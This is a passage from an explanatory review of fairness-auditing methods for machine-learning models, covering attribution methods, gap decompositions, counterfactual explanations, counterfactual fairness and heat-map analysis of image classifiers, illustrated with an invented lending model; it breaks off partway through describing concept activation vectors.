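Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, designed integrated gradients for neural networks. A gradient measures how fast the output changes as one input changes slightly, so on its own it can miss an input's effect where the output is flat. For example, suppose an output rises from 0 to 1 as an input goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At an input of 2 the gradient is zero, even though the input raised the output from 0 to 1.

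The remedy is to move in a straight line from a baseline x′ to the actual case x and add up the gradients on the way:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ dα

F is the model, and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the case. In practice, a computer averages the gradient at 20 to 300 points. The contributions add up to F(x) − F(x′). The gradients of the lender's model are always 10 for income and −20 for district, so the formula reduces to weight × (value − baseline value). With the means as the baseline, it again gives 2.5 for income and −13 for district.

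The methods agree on the lender's score because the inputs do not interact. Sundararajan and colleagues show how the methods can disagree, using a function that returns the smaller of two inputs. If the baseline is 0 for both inputs and the case has values of 1 and 3, the function returns 1. The first input is smaller all along the straight line from the baseline to the case, so integrated gradients attribute the whole output to it, while Shapley values attribute half to each input. If the second input were a proxy for race, only Shapley values would show it contributing to the output. Sundararajan and colleagues call the choice between the two results somewhat subjective.

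Theorems do not settle the choice either. In *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) report that other researchers found counterexamples to the original claims that integrated gradients are unique. They supply new sets of requirements that, within a class of methods, only integrated gradients meet. Shapley values are also the only method to meet a different list of requirements, so an auditor has to decide which requirements matter. Integrated gradients also need a model whose output changes smoothly, which rules out decision trees and the lender's yes-or-no decision.

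### Splitting a gap in scores

Contributions that add up for each applicant still add up after averaging. SHAP's *Explaining quantitative measures of fairness*, a tutorial for the SHAP software, uses this to split a group gap. It calculates every person's contributions against one common reference, averages them within each group and subtracts. For the lender, with all applicants as the reference:

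| | Group 1 average | Group 2 average | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 10 × (5 − 4.75) = 2.5 | 10 × (4.5 − 4.75) = −2.5 | 5 |
| District | −20 × (0.1 − 0.35) = 5 | −20 × (0.6 − 0.35) = −5 | 10 |
| Total | 7.5 | −7.5 | 15 |

District accounts for 10 of the 15 points and income for 5. The auditor now knows that the flag deserves attention first.

The split is also useful when there is no gap. If Group 2's mean income were 60,000, both groups would have a mean score of 48. Income would contribute −10 to the difference and district +10, so the total would be zero even though the district flag would still lower Group 2's mean score as much as before.

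The tutorial demonstrates such a case with 10,000 simulated loan applicants, whose true risk of default is unrelated to sex. The model predicts default from job history, reported income, credit inquiries and late payments. When the simulation lowers women's reported income by random amounts of up to 30,000, women's predicted risk rises, and the split correctly assigns the gap to reported income. A different error, recording defaults for 30% of women instead of 40%, produces no significant gap until the model also receives a shopping score that differs between men and women, because none of the four original inputs is related to sex. Adding an error in women's job history cancels that gap in the total, but both errors remain visible in the split.

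However, the method cannot identify the cause of a contribution. The tutorial notes that reported income would make the same contribution to the gap if women really earned less. An error in the labels also appears as a contribution from the shopping score, even though the score is measured correctly. The tutorial correctly separates this label error from the error in job history by adding sex as an input. The shopping score's contribution then moves entirely to sex, while job history's contribution stays the same. This test works here because true default is unrelated to sex. In real data, the contribution from sex could also reflect a genuine difference in default rates.

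### Splitting a gap in error rates

The SHAP tutorial notes that the same approach extends to equalized odds and equal opportunity. To split a gap in true positive rates, an auditor keeps only the applicants who repaid, explains the decision instead of the score, and compares the groups' average contributions as before. Using only defaulters splits the gap in false positive rates.

Begley, Schwedes and colleagues (2020), in *Explainability for fair machine learning*, worked out the formulas. In their version the contributions satisfy

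Σ Φᵢ = E[f(x) | Y = 1, A = 1] − E[f(x) | Y = 1, A = 2]

where E means the average, and A and Y stand for group and repayment as before. Begley and colleagues let f be the predicted probability of repayment, so their total is a gap in average predictions. It equals the gap in approval rates only if the lender approves each applicant with that probability. A lender with a fixed cut-off should let f be the actual decision, 1 or 0.

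Suppose the invented lender has records of ten people in each group who would repay:

| Applicants who would repay | Decision | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earn 50,000, unflagged district | Approve | 8 | 4 |
| Earn 50,000, flagged district | Refuse | 1 | 5 |
| Earn 30,000, unflagged district | Refuse | 1 | 1 |

The true positive rate is 80% in Group 1 and 40% in Group 2. Compared with a reference person who earns 50,000 in an unflagged district, every refusal in the second row is due to the district flag, and every refusal in the third is due to low income. On average, district lowers approval by 10 points in Group 1 and 50 in Group 2, while income lowers it by 10 in both. District therefore accounts for the whole 40-point gap.

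If the reference person's income is raised to 70,000, each refusal in the second row counts half against income and half against district, as in the earlier example. Income's average contribution becomes −15 points in Group 1 and −35 in Group 2, and district's becomes −5 and −25. Each input now accounts for 20 points of the gap, although the two groups have the same incomes. Income's 20 points reflect its interaction with the flag. Running the model without the flag would show this, because both groups' rates would become 90%.

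In *Shapley meets Rawls*, Amri-Jouidel, Kemel and Mussard (2026) split gaps in selection rates, true positive rates and false positive rates into contributions from each input, and test whether each contribution is statistically significant. They also argue for looking at an input's contribution within each group as well as the difference between groups. If income raises approval rates for both sexes but helps men more, reducing its role narrows the gap but lowers approval rates for both. If marital status helps men and hurts women, reducing its role also narrows the gap, but raises the approval rate for women.

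They tested the method on a well-known US census dataset used to predict who has a high income. Under most of the five attribution rules they compared, age and weekly hours counted against women, while marital status counted against men. Begley and colleagues used the same data and found that marital status was a major source of the gap between the sexes. The two studies used different models and different ways of splitting the gap, so their results reflect those choices as well as the data.

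### The choice of reference population

For the lender's score, the common reference cancels out of the group split, because subtracting the same mean from both groups leaves their difference unchanged. It does not cancel out of an individual explanation. The applicant who earns 50,000 in a flagged district can receive any of these:

| Reference population | Mean score | Income | District | Applicant's score |
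|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 40.5 | +2.5 | −13 | 30 |
| Group 2 | 33 | +5 | −8 | 30 |
| Group 1 | 48 | 0 | −18 | 30 |

All three are arithmetically correct, but they compare the applicant with different people, so an explanation is incomplete unless it states its reference. The flag appears to lower the score less when the reference is Group 2, because 60% of that group has it. A lender that wanted to play down the flag could choose this reference without falsifying anything. The comparison with Group 1 is more relevant to discrimination because it explains why this applicant scores 18 points below the average member of the other group.

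Using a separate reference for each group is worse, because it can create a difference in contributions that does not come from the model. In *Do Fair Models Reason Fairly?*, Popoola and Sheppard (2026) compare an applicant who earns 60,000, from a group that averages 50,000, with one who earns 62,000, from a group that averages 55,000. The model gives income the same weight for both. If each group's average is the reference, the contributions of income are proportional to 60 − 50 = 10 and 62 − 55 = 7 (in thousands), so income seems to help the lower earner more. If the reference is 50,000 for both, the values are 10 and 12, and the difference of 2 matches the difference in income.

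In a group split, using a separate reference for each group would hide the lender's gap from an auditor who looked only at the contributions. Each group's contributions would average zero, because deviations from a group's own mean always do. The 15-point gap would appear only in the starting scores of 48 and 33.

### Why a zero for the protected attribute does not show fairness

The lender's model does not use group as an input. If an analyst adds group to the data as an extra column, changing its value does not change any score, so its contribution is zero for every applicant. The 15-point gap remains because income and district are both associated with group.

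Begley and colleagues produced the same pattern in a trained model. They took a neural network that predicted income from the census data and trained it further with a penalty for changing its prediction when only sex changed. The contribution of sex fell to zero, but the gap between the sexes in average predictions fell only from 0.193 to 0.184, and the two versions of the network agreed on more than 98% of the test cases. The contributions of marital status and relationship had risen to compensate. A developer could therefore eliminate one input's contribution without making the model much fairer. The total is harder to manipulate because it must equal the gap, which is a good reason to report it alongside the separate contributions.

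An auditor can also make the reverse error. If the lender added 15 points to the score of everyone in Group 2, the mean scores would be equal, but group membership would contribute +7.5 for each member of Group 2 and −7.5 for each member of Group 1. An auditor who required that contribution to be zero would reject this model even though it closes the gap in mean scores. Whether the law permits such an adjustment is a separate matter.

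*A Critical Survey on Fairness Benefits of Explainable AI* (Deck, Schoeffer and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 175 articles and found that some treat a low contribution from a protected attribute as a guarantee of demographic parity. It concludes that a low contribution is neither necessary nor sufficient for group fairness. One reason is that other inputs can act as proxies for the protected attribute. The other is that groups can differ in their base rates, such as the share who repay, so a model may have to use group membership to equalise outcomes.

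*Biased Models Have Biased Explanations* (Jain, Reddy and Ghosh, 2020) mistakenly defines demographic parity as a negligible SHAP value for the protected attribute. Under that definition, the lender's model would satisfy demographic parity despite a 15-point gap between groups.

Dividing the whole gap among the inputs still leaves the question of whether differences in those inputs are fair. Five points of the lender's gap come from income, which most people would accept as relevant to a loan. Deck and colleagues object that treating such differences as automatically fair assumes they result from personal choices and not from structural injustice, an assumption that can't be tested by dividing up the gap.

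### Correlated inputs

Whether group membership gets an attribution of zero depends on how the method handles correlated inputs. The calculations so far ignore correlations. They either change one input while holding the others fixed, or fill in missing values without using the known ones. Other versions of the Shapley value account for correlations by filling in missing values based on the known ones.

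Suppose an observer knows nothing about an applicant and expects the average score of 40.5. If the observer then learns only that the applicant is in Group 2, they should expect a score of 33, which is 7.5 lower. Group 2's lower average income accounts for 2.5 points of this drop, and its larger share of applicants in flagged districts accounts for the other 5. Group therefore helps to predict the model's score even though the model does not use it as an input.

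The −7.5 is not yet a Shapley value, which also averages over cases where the observer learns group later. The district part of the score, −20 × flag, is small enough to show the full calculation for a flagged member of Group 2. Its average is −7 across all applicants, −12 in Group 2 and −20 for anyone flagged:

| What the observer learns first | Contribution of group | Contribution of district |
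|---|---|---|
| Group | −12 − (−7) = −5 | −20 − (−12) = −8 |
| District | 0 | −20 − (−7) = −13 |
| Shapley value (average) | −2.5 | −10.5 |

Breaking the correlation gives contributions of 0 for group membership and −13 for the flag. Keeping it gives the same total but attributes 2.5 of the 13 points to group membership instead of the flag.

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that each version suits a different question. Breaking correlations shows how the output would change if only one input changed. An auditor needs this version to find out whether the formula uses race. Keeping correlations shows how learning a fact about a person changes the output we should expect for them, so it can show that a model's scores depend on race even when the model excludes it.

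Chen and colleagues illustrate this with health survey data on 25,535 people. They trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size, but not body mass index. Body mass index had no contribution when correlations were broken, but it had one when they were kept, because it is related to the inputs the model did use. They suggest that keeping correlations could expose hidden dependence on a protected attribute, but add that an ordinary correlation analysis could also identify proxies for it.

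Chen and colleagues recommend breaking the correlations between inputs when explaining to applicants how to get a loan. They trained a model on loans from the company LendingClub, ranked each applicant's inputs by contribution with correlations either broken or kept, and replaced up to ten inputs with the average, one at a time. Predicted risk fell much faster with the ranking that broke correlations. This is unsurprising because, in a linear model, that ranking starts with the inputs whose replacement changes the output most. In a separate test on simulated data, keeping correlations recovered more of the 40 genes, out of 1,000 candidates, that determined drug response.

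Breaking the correlations between inputs can test the model on people who could not exist, such as a newborn with a 20-year work history, and the model's output for such cases may mean little. Keeping the correlations requires an estimate of how all the inputs vary together, which is difficult when there are many. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP values with correlations kept but often approximate them by treating inputs as independent, so an auditor has to check the software's settings to find out which version a report used.

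A protected attribute can get zero from both versions even when outputs depend on it. Mougan, State and colleagues (2023) prove this with an example in *Beyond Demographic Parity*. A score equals an input that takes the values −2, −1, 1 and 2 equally often. Everyone with −1 or 1 belongs to one group, and everyone with −2 or 2 belongs to the other. Changing only a person's group doesn't change their score, and learning their group leaves their expected score at 0. But with a cut-off of 1.5, the lender would approve half of the second group and nobody in the first.

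### Comparing whole distributions of attributions

Averages miss differences of this kind, so some tests compare the full distribution of contributions in each group. Jain and colleagues trained a model to imitate COMPAS scores, then compared the distributions of race's contribution for white and Black defendants. They used the Wasserstein distance, which is the average amount by which values must move to turn one distribution into the other. Among people with the same outcome, the distances were 0.100 and 0.110. Randomly shuffling race reduced these to 0.012 and 0.010.

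The imitation relied on race more than chance would explain, but this does not establish that COMPAS did, because race may again have stood in for inputs missing from the public data. The test also measures only the contribution of race itself, so it would miss a model that relied entirely on proxies for race.

Mougan and colleagues examine the contributions of all the other inputs together. They divide the data into three parts and train the model on the first. On the second, they calculate each person's Shapley values and train another model, the "inspector", to predict the person's group from those values. They test the inspector on the third part using the AUC, which is the probability that it correctly ranks two randomly chosen people from different groups. An AUC of ½ is no better than guessing, and a significantly different value means the contributions carry information about group.

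This test is stricter than demographic parity. If the contributions are unrelated to group, so is their sum, the prediction, but the reverse does not hold. Mougan and colleagues give an example of a model that adds two inputs. In one group the first input averages 2 and the second −2, and in the other group these averages are swapped. Predictions have the same distribution in both groups, but the contributions do not. Their calculation measures each group against its own mean, which removes most of the difference in contributions. With a common reference, the first input contributes 2 on average in one group and −2 in the other.

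In a simulation with 10,000 cases, Mougan and colleagues included an input that was related to group but irrelevant to the label. A test on the raw inputs falsely flagged the model, while the inspector's AUC stayed close to ½ because the model had learned not to use that input. On US census data, the inspector detected differences between racial groups that a test of the predictions did not. Its coefficients indicated that education was a strong proxy and weekly hours a weaker one.

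An inspector can beat chance even when the model applies the same rule to everyone. Ferrara, a co-author of the method, therefore goes too far in holding that beating chance proves that the model treats the groups differently. Without the district flag, the invented lender's score is 10 × income for everyone. Group 2 still earns less on average, so income contributions still help to identify group, and a good inspector with enough data will beat chance. For a linear model with correlations broken, each contribution is the input shifted and rescaled, so the test cannot distinguish different rules for the two groups from differences in their inputs.

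An AUC of ½ is not conclusive either, because the inspector may be too simple. Mougan and colleagues used logistic regression, which can only detect a difference if contributions tend to be higher in one group. In their example with scores of −2, −1, 1 and 2, neither group's contributions tend to be higher, so logistic regression would have an AUC of ½. A small decision tree could identify every person's group from whether their contribution is near zero or far from it.

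## Finding what change would reverse a decision

Attributions divide a score among the inputs. A counterfactual explanation instead looks for the most similar case that the model would decide the other way. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*, give the example of a bank telling a refused applicant that an income of £45,000 instead of £30,000 would have secured the loan. The search looks for the case x′ that solves

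minimise d(x, x′) subject to f(x′) ≠ f(x)

where x is the actual case, f(x) is the model's decision and d is the distance between two cases. The investigator needs to run the model but does not need to see inside it.

The invented lender's applicant who earns 50,000 in a flagged district scores 30 and needs 40:

| Change | New score | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Move to an unflagged district | 10 × 5 = 50 | Approve |
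| Raise income from 50,000 to 60,000 | 10 × 6 − 20 = 40 | Approve |
| Change group | 30 | Refuse |

The first result proves that the applicant would have got the loan with the same income in another district. It does not prove that the flag is unjustified or that it harms one group more than the other. To show that it harms one group more, the auditor also needs to know that 60% of Group 2 and 10% of Group 1 come from flagged districts.

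The second result is just as true but sounds harmless. Someone who earns 30,000 in an unflagged district also scores 30 and needs another 10,000. The same explanation therefore fits both a refusal that depends on the flag and one that does not.

The third result shows that the lender does not use group directly. Like a zero attribution, it does not rule out a proxy.

Whether the move or the pay rise is the "nearest" change depends on how the distance measure weighs a change of district against a change in income, which the model does not determine. Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021), in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, warn that similarity is so vague that different ways of defining it can produce contradictory verdicts. Wachter and colleagues do not prescribe a distance measure. They suggest giving people several explanations, and an auditor has even more reason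 to examine them all.

### Changing only the protected attribute

The simplest test is to change the protected attribute, leave everything else the same and run the model again. In *PreCoF*, Goethals, Martens and Calders (2023) call it explicit bias if the change turns an unfavourable decision into a favourable one. They count these cases separately for each group, because a complicated model can favour one group in some cases and another group in others.

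One of their models, a random forest, predicted whether juvenile offenders in Catalonia would reoffend, with foreign status as an input. In the test data, it predicted that 28 foreigners would reoffend. For seven of them, or 25%, changing the record from foreigner to local reversed the prediction. Changing the record from local to foreigner did not reverse the prediction for any local who was predicted to reoffend.

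This is direct evidence that foreign status counted against some people in the model's decisions. The share of people affected is less certain, because with only 28 people the 95% confidence interval runs from about 13% to 43%. Foreign status may also have raised the predicted risk of the other 21 without changing the outcome.

Testing one attribute at a time can miss bias against a combination of attributes. If a model approved only white men, it would still refuse a Black woman if only her race or only her sex were changed. Goethals and colleagues therefore suggest also changing several protected attributes together.

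### Comparing the inputs that reverse decisions in each group

To look for proxies, Goethals and colleagues remove the protected attribute and retrain the model. For every person with an unfavourable decision, they then change one remaining input at a time, trying common categories or a range of typical numbers, and record which inputs can reverse the decision. Their measure is

PreCoF(j) = R(j, protected group) − R(j, other group)

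where R(j, group) is the share of the group's refused members for whom changing input j alone is enough.

In the earlier table of loan decisions, the lender refused two applicants in Group 1 who would have repaid, one because of the flag, and six in Group 2, five because of the flag. Changing district would reverse 50% of these refusals in Group 1 and 83% in Group 2, so PreCoF for district is 33 percentage points. Enough extra income would reverse every refusal in both groups, so PreCoF for income is zero. PreCoF is also zero for an input that is related to group but that the model ignores, which makes it more specific than a search for correlations.

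In Catalonia, the input that stood out after the removal of foreign status was national group. Changing it, typically to Spanish, reversed far more of the foreigners' predictions than the locals'. Goethals and colleagues then removed national group too:

| Model | Gap in favourable predictions | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| With foreign status | 17.5 points | 72.0% |
| Without foreign status | 11.9 points | 72.4% |
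| Without foreign status or national group | 1.0 point | 70.8% |

The middle gap is doubtful because the two rates the paper prints beside it, 81.2% and 75.2%, differ by only 6 percentage points. Whichever figure is right, deleting the protected attribute left a gap that almost disappeared once its proxy was removed. National group is an obvious proxy for foreign status, so this result is mainly a check on the method.

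In the data on pupils' grades, girls had higher average grades than boys, but the model predicted success for fewer of them. Three boys would have received a better prediction as girls, while no girl would have received a better one as a boy, so the explicit bias was against boys. Removing sex from the model's inputs widened the gap against girls from 4.3 to 11.5 points. PreCoF pointed to school as the attribute the model used against girls, because more girls attended the school with lower average grades.

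PreCoF can miss an input's effect on people who are far from the cut-off. An applicant who earns 30,000 in a flagged district scores 10, and removing the flag raises the score only to 30. The lender still refuses, so district does not count as a reason, even though the flag lowered this applicant's score by the same 20 points as anyone else's. If many of Group 2's refused applicants were in this position, PreCoF would understate the flag's role and could even be negative. Goethals and colleagues found this problem in juvenile COMPAS data, where every input reversed more predictions for defendants who were not African American, because those defendants were closer to the cut-off on average. Changing two or more inputs together would help, but the number of combinations grows quickly.

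In *Counterfactual Reasoning for Bias Evaluation and Detection*, Cornacchia, Anelli and colleagues (2023) look for proxies by training a second classifier to predict a person's group from the inputs that the first model uses. They find changes to a refused applicant's inputs that would get the loan approved, then check whether the second classifier places the changed applicant in the other group. They compare how often this happens for each group. In their example, the bank refuses a woman called Anna. She would be approved with a longer job contract and a higher income, but the classifier predicts that an applicant with those changes is a man.

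They say this demonstrates bias, but it could also happen if the bank used income properly and men earned more. The result also depends on which counterfactual the search finds. A classifier that predicts "Group 2" for everyone from a flagged district would reclassify the invented applicant if the district changed, but not if the applicant's pay rose.

### Why advice for applicants can hide bias

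Software that advises applicants often rules out changes to fixed characteristics and changes that would create an unrealistic person, because applicants can't follow such advice. In *Explainability Methods to Detect and Measure Discrimination in Machine Learning Models*, Goethals, Martens and Calders deliberately impose neither limit, because both can hide bias. They imagine hiring data in which all the men are tall and all the women are short. A realistic counterfactual for a woman could never make her taller, so it would never reveal that the model selects on height. Similarly, they note that "Change your native language to English" is valuable evidence of bias even though it is useless as advice.

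If the invented lender's software treated district as fixed, the refused applicant would receive only the advice to earn another 10,000. The advice would be correct, but an auditor who read thousands of such letters would never learn about the flag. Wachter and colleagues want counterfactuals to help people understand a decision, contest it and get a better one next time. These aims can conflict, because the best ground for contesting a decision may be a change that nobody can make. An auditor should run the search without limits on which features can change.

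### Comparing how far each group must move

Recourse is the ability to get a better decision by changing one's circumstances. Researchers compare groups by their burden, which is the average distance between refused people and their nearest counterfactuals:

Burden(G) = (1 / |G|) × Σ d(xᵢ, xᵢ′)

where |G| is the number of refused people in group G.

Burden can miss a large gap in refusals. Suppose that, among applicants who would have repaid, a lender refuses two out of ten in Group 1 and six out of ten in Group 2. If each of those refused would have needed 10,000 more in income to be approved, an auditor who measures distance as extra income will find the same burden in both groups.

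Fragkathoulas and colleagues describe a version that corrects for this. It adds up the distances for the applicants who would have repaid but whom the model refused, then divides the total by the number of all applicants who would have repaid and by the number of inputs. With income measured in tens of thousands, the result is (2 × 1) / (10 × 2) = 0.1 for Group 1 and (6 × 1) / (10 × 2) = 0.3 for Group 2.

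An average can also hide how the effort needed to reverse a decision varies within a group. Kavouras, Giannopoulos and colleagues (2023), in *Fairness Aware Counterfactuals for Subgroups*, imagine a company whose model turned down five employees of each of two races for promotion. The average effort needed to reverse the decision is 2 for the first race and 2.2 for the second, which suggests bias against the second. But one employee of the second race needs an effort of 6, and the other four need 2 or less, compared with only three of the five employees of the first race. If an effort above 2 is unrealistic, the first race is worse off.

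All these costs depend on someone's judgment of how hard it is to change job, study longer or earn more, so Kavouras and colleagues propose some measures that don't use costs. One compares the share of people in each group who could reverse the decision by making at least one of a fixed set of changes. Another counts, for each group, how many of those changes would work for at least a chosen share of its members, such as 70%.

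### Searching for disadvantaged subgroups

Their method, FACTS, applies such measures to many subgroups:

1. Among people with unfavourable decisions, find combinations of characteristics that are common in both protected groups, such as clerical workers with full-time jobs.
2. Take candidate changes from combinations that are common among people with favourable decisions.
3. Apply each suitable change to everyone in a subgroup, and calculate the share of men and of women whose decision it reverses.
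4. Score the difference by each measure of fairness and rank the subgroups.

Kavouras and colleagues tested FACTS on a logistic regression trained on the US census data that earlier studies used to predict high income. Among salespeople aged 41 to 50, the share for whom the changes FACTS tried reversed a low-income prediction was 32 percentage points lower for women than for men. Moving to a managerial job, for example, reversed the prediction for 40% of the men.

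The rankings depended heavily on the measure of bias. One subgroup consisted of white people aged 41 to 50 who had never married and did not live in a family. Changing their records to married reversed the prediction for 70.5% of the women, just above the 70% threshold, but no change reached that threshold for the men. FACTS therefore gave the subgroup an infinite score for bias against men and ranked it first. When the measure was simply the share of each sex who could reverse the prediction, the difference was 11 percentage points and the subgroup ranked 2,950th. Some ranks exceeded 10,000. With that many comparisons, an auditor would also need to correct for chance findings and retest the top subgroups on new data.

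In the same census data, Goethals and colleagues also found that changing marital status reversed more predictions for women than for men, but they treat this as a sign that marital status disadvantages women. FACTS counts the result in women's favour because it treats a change that works as an opportunity. The right reading depends on whether people can reasonably be expected to make the change. If a training course would help more women than men, women have better recourse. But if getting married or leaving a flagged district would help more of them, the result is better evidence of which attributes lower their chances of a favourable prediction.

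### Matching real people across groups

In *Do Fair Models Reason Fairly?*, Popoola and Sheppard avoid unrealistic combinations of inputs by comparing each person with a real person from the other group. They first choose the financial inputs that a lender may properly use, such as income and debt, and put them on a common scale. They then match each applicant with the person from the other group who has the same label and the closest financial inputs. They can reject a match that is too distant.

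They then use integrated gradients to explain the model's output for both people, with the same reference for each. They rescale each list of attributions to length 1, giving g and g̃, and calculate

Score = ½ × ‖g − g̃‖

where ‖g − g̃‖ is the straight-line distance between the two lists. A score of 0 means that the inputs contribute in the same proportions, and 1 means that the attributions are exactly opposed. Each pair falls into one of four classes:

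| | Same reasoning | Different reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Same decision | Fully fair | Hidden bias |
| Different decision | Unfair outcome | Severely unfair |

Popoola and Sheppard also developed a training method that penalises errors, gaps in equalized odds and differences in attributions. They compared it with ordinary training and with existing methods for making outcomes fairer, using German credit records from the 1990s and US mortgage data from 2024:

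| Data and training | Average score | Pairs with hidden bias |
|---|---|---|
| German credit, ordinary training | 0.559 | 68% |
| German credit, three outcome-fairness methods | 0.536 to 0.547 | 90% to 92% |
| German credit, new method | 0.208 | 17% |
| US mortgages, ordinary training | 0.360 | 51% |
| US mortgages, new method | 0.159 | 1% |

Their discussion gives 0.26 instead of 0.159 for the last model. They explain that the figures in the second row are high because these methods make the decisions agree but not the reasons, which moves pairs from the severely unfair class to the hidden bias class.

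These percentages probably overstate how often the models applied different rules to different groups. Matched people still differ in their other inputs, and somewhat in the financial ones, so their attributions can differ even under a single rule. Popoola and Sheppard's simulated data suggest that this effect is large. The labels depended only on financial inputs that were unrelated to group, so treating the groups differently would have done little to improve a model's accuracy. Yet 39% of pairs fell in the hidden bias class after ordinary training, and the new method reduced this only to 30%. A useful control would be to match each person with someone from their own group and measure how much higher the score is for matches across groups.

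Popoola and Sheppard also suggest that consistent reasoning naturally leads to fairer outcomes. In one test on the German data, the equalized odds gap fell to exactly zero even after they dropped the penalty for unequal outcomes, but the model had probably learned to approve everyone. Its F1 score, which combines the share of approvals that were correct with the share of good borrowers approved, was 0.8235. Because 70% of the borrowers in this dataset are good risks, a model that approved everyone would have the same F1 score, 2 × 0.7 × 1 / (0.7 + 1) = 0.8235, and no gap.

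### Counterfactual fairness

The tests so far change a record or compare two records. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, ask a harder question: would the decision have been the same if the person had belonged to another group, with all the consequences of that difference? They require

P(Ŷ[A←a] = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ[A←a′] = y | X = x, A = a)

for every outcome y and every other group a′. A is the person's actual group, X stands for their other characteristics, and Ŷ[A←a′] is the decision they would have received in group a′. Calculating it takes three steps:

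1. Use what is known about the person to infer the hidden background factors U that group does not affect.
2. Set the group to a′.
3. Recalculate everything that group affects, including the decision.

The answer depends on a causal model, which is a set of equations for how each characteristic arises. Suppose that group affects district but not income, and that each person has a hidden factor U, spread evenly between 0 and 1. Members of Group 2 live in a flagged district if U is below 0.6, and members of Group 1 if U is below 0.1. The refused applicant belongs to Group 2 and lives in a flagged district, so U is below 0.6, with a 1 in 6 chance of being below 0.1. As a member of Group 1, the applicant would therefore have had a 5 in 6 chance of avoiding the flag and getting the loan. The lender fails the test, even though changing only the recorded group had no effect.

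Suppose instead that members of Group 1 live in flagged districts when U is above 0.9. This is still 10% of them, so the data look the same, but the applicant would certainly have avoided the flag. Kusner and colleagues acknowledge that infinitely many sets of equations can fit the same data, even experimental data, and they recommend treating the causal model as provisional.

Their approach can favour using the protected attribute. In one example, aggressive drivers prefer red cars and have more accidents. Members of one race also prefer red cars but drive no more aggressively than anyone else. An insurer that charges more for red cars penalises that race without reason. A linear model that also includes race can separate the two causes of owning a red car, so the insurer can charge only for aggressive driving.

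Kusner and colleagues also applied the approach to 21,790 US law students. They assumed that race and sex affect entrance test scores and earlier grades, and estimated each student's underlying knowledge as a hidden factor. Predicting first-year grades from that factor alone gave a typical error of 0.929, compared with 0.873 for a model that used every input. A version with stronger assumptions had an error of 0.918. These predictions meet their definition of fairness only if the assumed causes are right. Goethals and colleagues add that discrimination law in several countries does not require proof that the protected attribute caused the outcome, so the test could miss unlawful discrimination.

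### Can race or sex change while everything else stays fixed?

Asking whether a decision would change if a person's race or sex were different may not make sense. Causal models assume modularity, meaning that one causal path can change while the others keep working as before. *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning? (2020)* argues that sex breaks this assumption because many of its supposed effects are part of what sex is as a social status, so removing them would change the category itself.

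Kasirzadeh and Smart make a similar argument about race. The statement "If Nora had not been Latina, she would not have been denied the loan" requires a version of Nora who differs only in race. In the invented case, if being confined to certain districts is part of what it means to belong to Group 2, nobody can say what the same applicant would be like as a member of Group 1.

Kusner and colleagues reply that it is counterproductive to deny that race and sex can be causes. They treat a change of race as shorthand for many specific changes, each of which may be possible even if making them all together is not. For example, researchers can randomly assign names to job applications, which changes the race an employer perceives without changing anything else about the applicant. *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?* proposes a different kind of model, a diagram of the features that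 make up a social group. Its counterfactuals would describe how the meaning of the group would change if those features changed.

The objection applies much less to tests that only change a record. The Catalan result shows that the model's prediction changed when one entry in a young offender's file changed, which is enough to establish that the model used that entry. This result does not depend on what the offender's life would have been like as a local. Counterfactual fairness makes a claim about the person's whole life, so it needs both a defensible causal model and an account of what it means to change someone's group. Kasirzadeh and Smart ask researchers who make such claims to state both openly.

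## Finding shortcuts in image models

Auditors can check the lender's district flag by name, but an image model's inputs are unnamed pixels, and even a small image of 224 by 224 has 50,176 of them. Investigators first find the regions that affect the output, then work out which cue in those regions the model uses.

### How heat maps are made

A heat map is a feature attribution drawn as a picture, in which the colour of each pixel shows its contribution to the output. Integrated gradients can produce one, but the choice of baseline matters. With a black baseline, every black pixel gets a contribution of zero, even if the model relies on it. Expected gradients reduces this problem by using many real images as baselines:

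φᵢ(x) = average of (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ

The average runs over randomly chosen reference images x′ and random values of α between 0 and 1.

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts from the output and works backwards through the network. At each layer, it divides a unit's relevance among the units that feed it, in proportion to what each one supplied:

Rⱼ = Σₖ (zⱼₖ / Σⱼ zⱼₖ) × Rₖ

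Here zⱼₖ is the amount that unit j passed to unit k. If a unit with a relevance of 8 received 3 from one pixel and 1 from another, the pixels get 6 and 2.

Both methods show where the evidence is in an image, but often not which property of that region the model uses. For example, two models might each receive the same two pixels, with brightness 1 and 0. One adds the values to measure brightness, and the other subtracts the second from the first to measure contrast. With a black baseline, integrated gradients gives both models the same heat map, with 1 for the first pixel and 0 for the second. But if the second pixel also becomes 1, the first model's output rises to 2 and the other's falls to 0. Similarly, a highlighted mole could mean that a skin cancer model uses the mole's colour, its border or the sharpness of the photograph. To find out which, an investigator has to change one property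 while keeping the others fixed.

### Grouping heat maps

A single heat map may not be typical, and studying thousands one at a time is impractical. In *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) made an LRP heat map for every image in a class, shrank the maps to a common size and automatically clustered those with similar patterns. A person then needs to look at only a few examples from each cluster.

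Researchers used an explainability method to show that an image classifier relied on a photographer's source tag to recognise horses. The tag appeared on about a fifth of the horse pictures, and without it the classifier no longer recognised those pictures as horses. When the researchers pasted the tag onto a picture of a car, the classifier labelled it a horse. They compared this to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to unintended cues from the people around it.

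The clustering compares patterns by position, so it works best for a cue that stays in one place, such as a tag in a corner. If the cue's position varies between images, its maps may end up in several clusters.

### Testing for a concept

Testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV), which Google researchers introduced in 2018, starts from an idea that a person can name. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a skin cancer classifier is sensitive to dark skin:

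1. Collect images that show dark skin and a comparison set that does not.
2. Run both sets through the model and record the activations, which are the numbers that one internal layer produces for each image.
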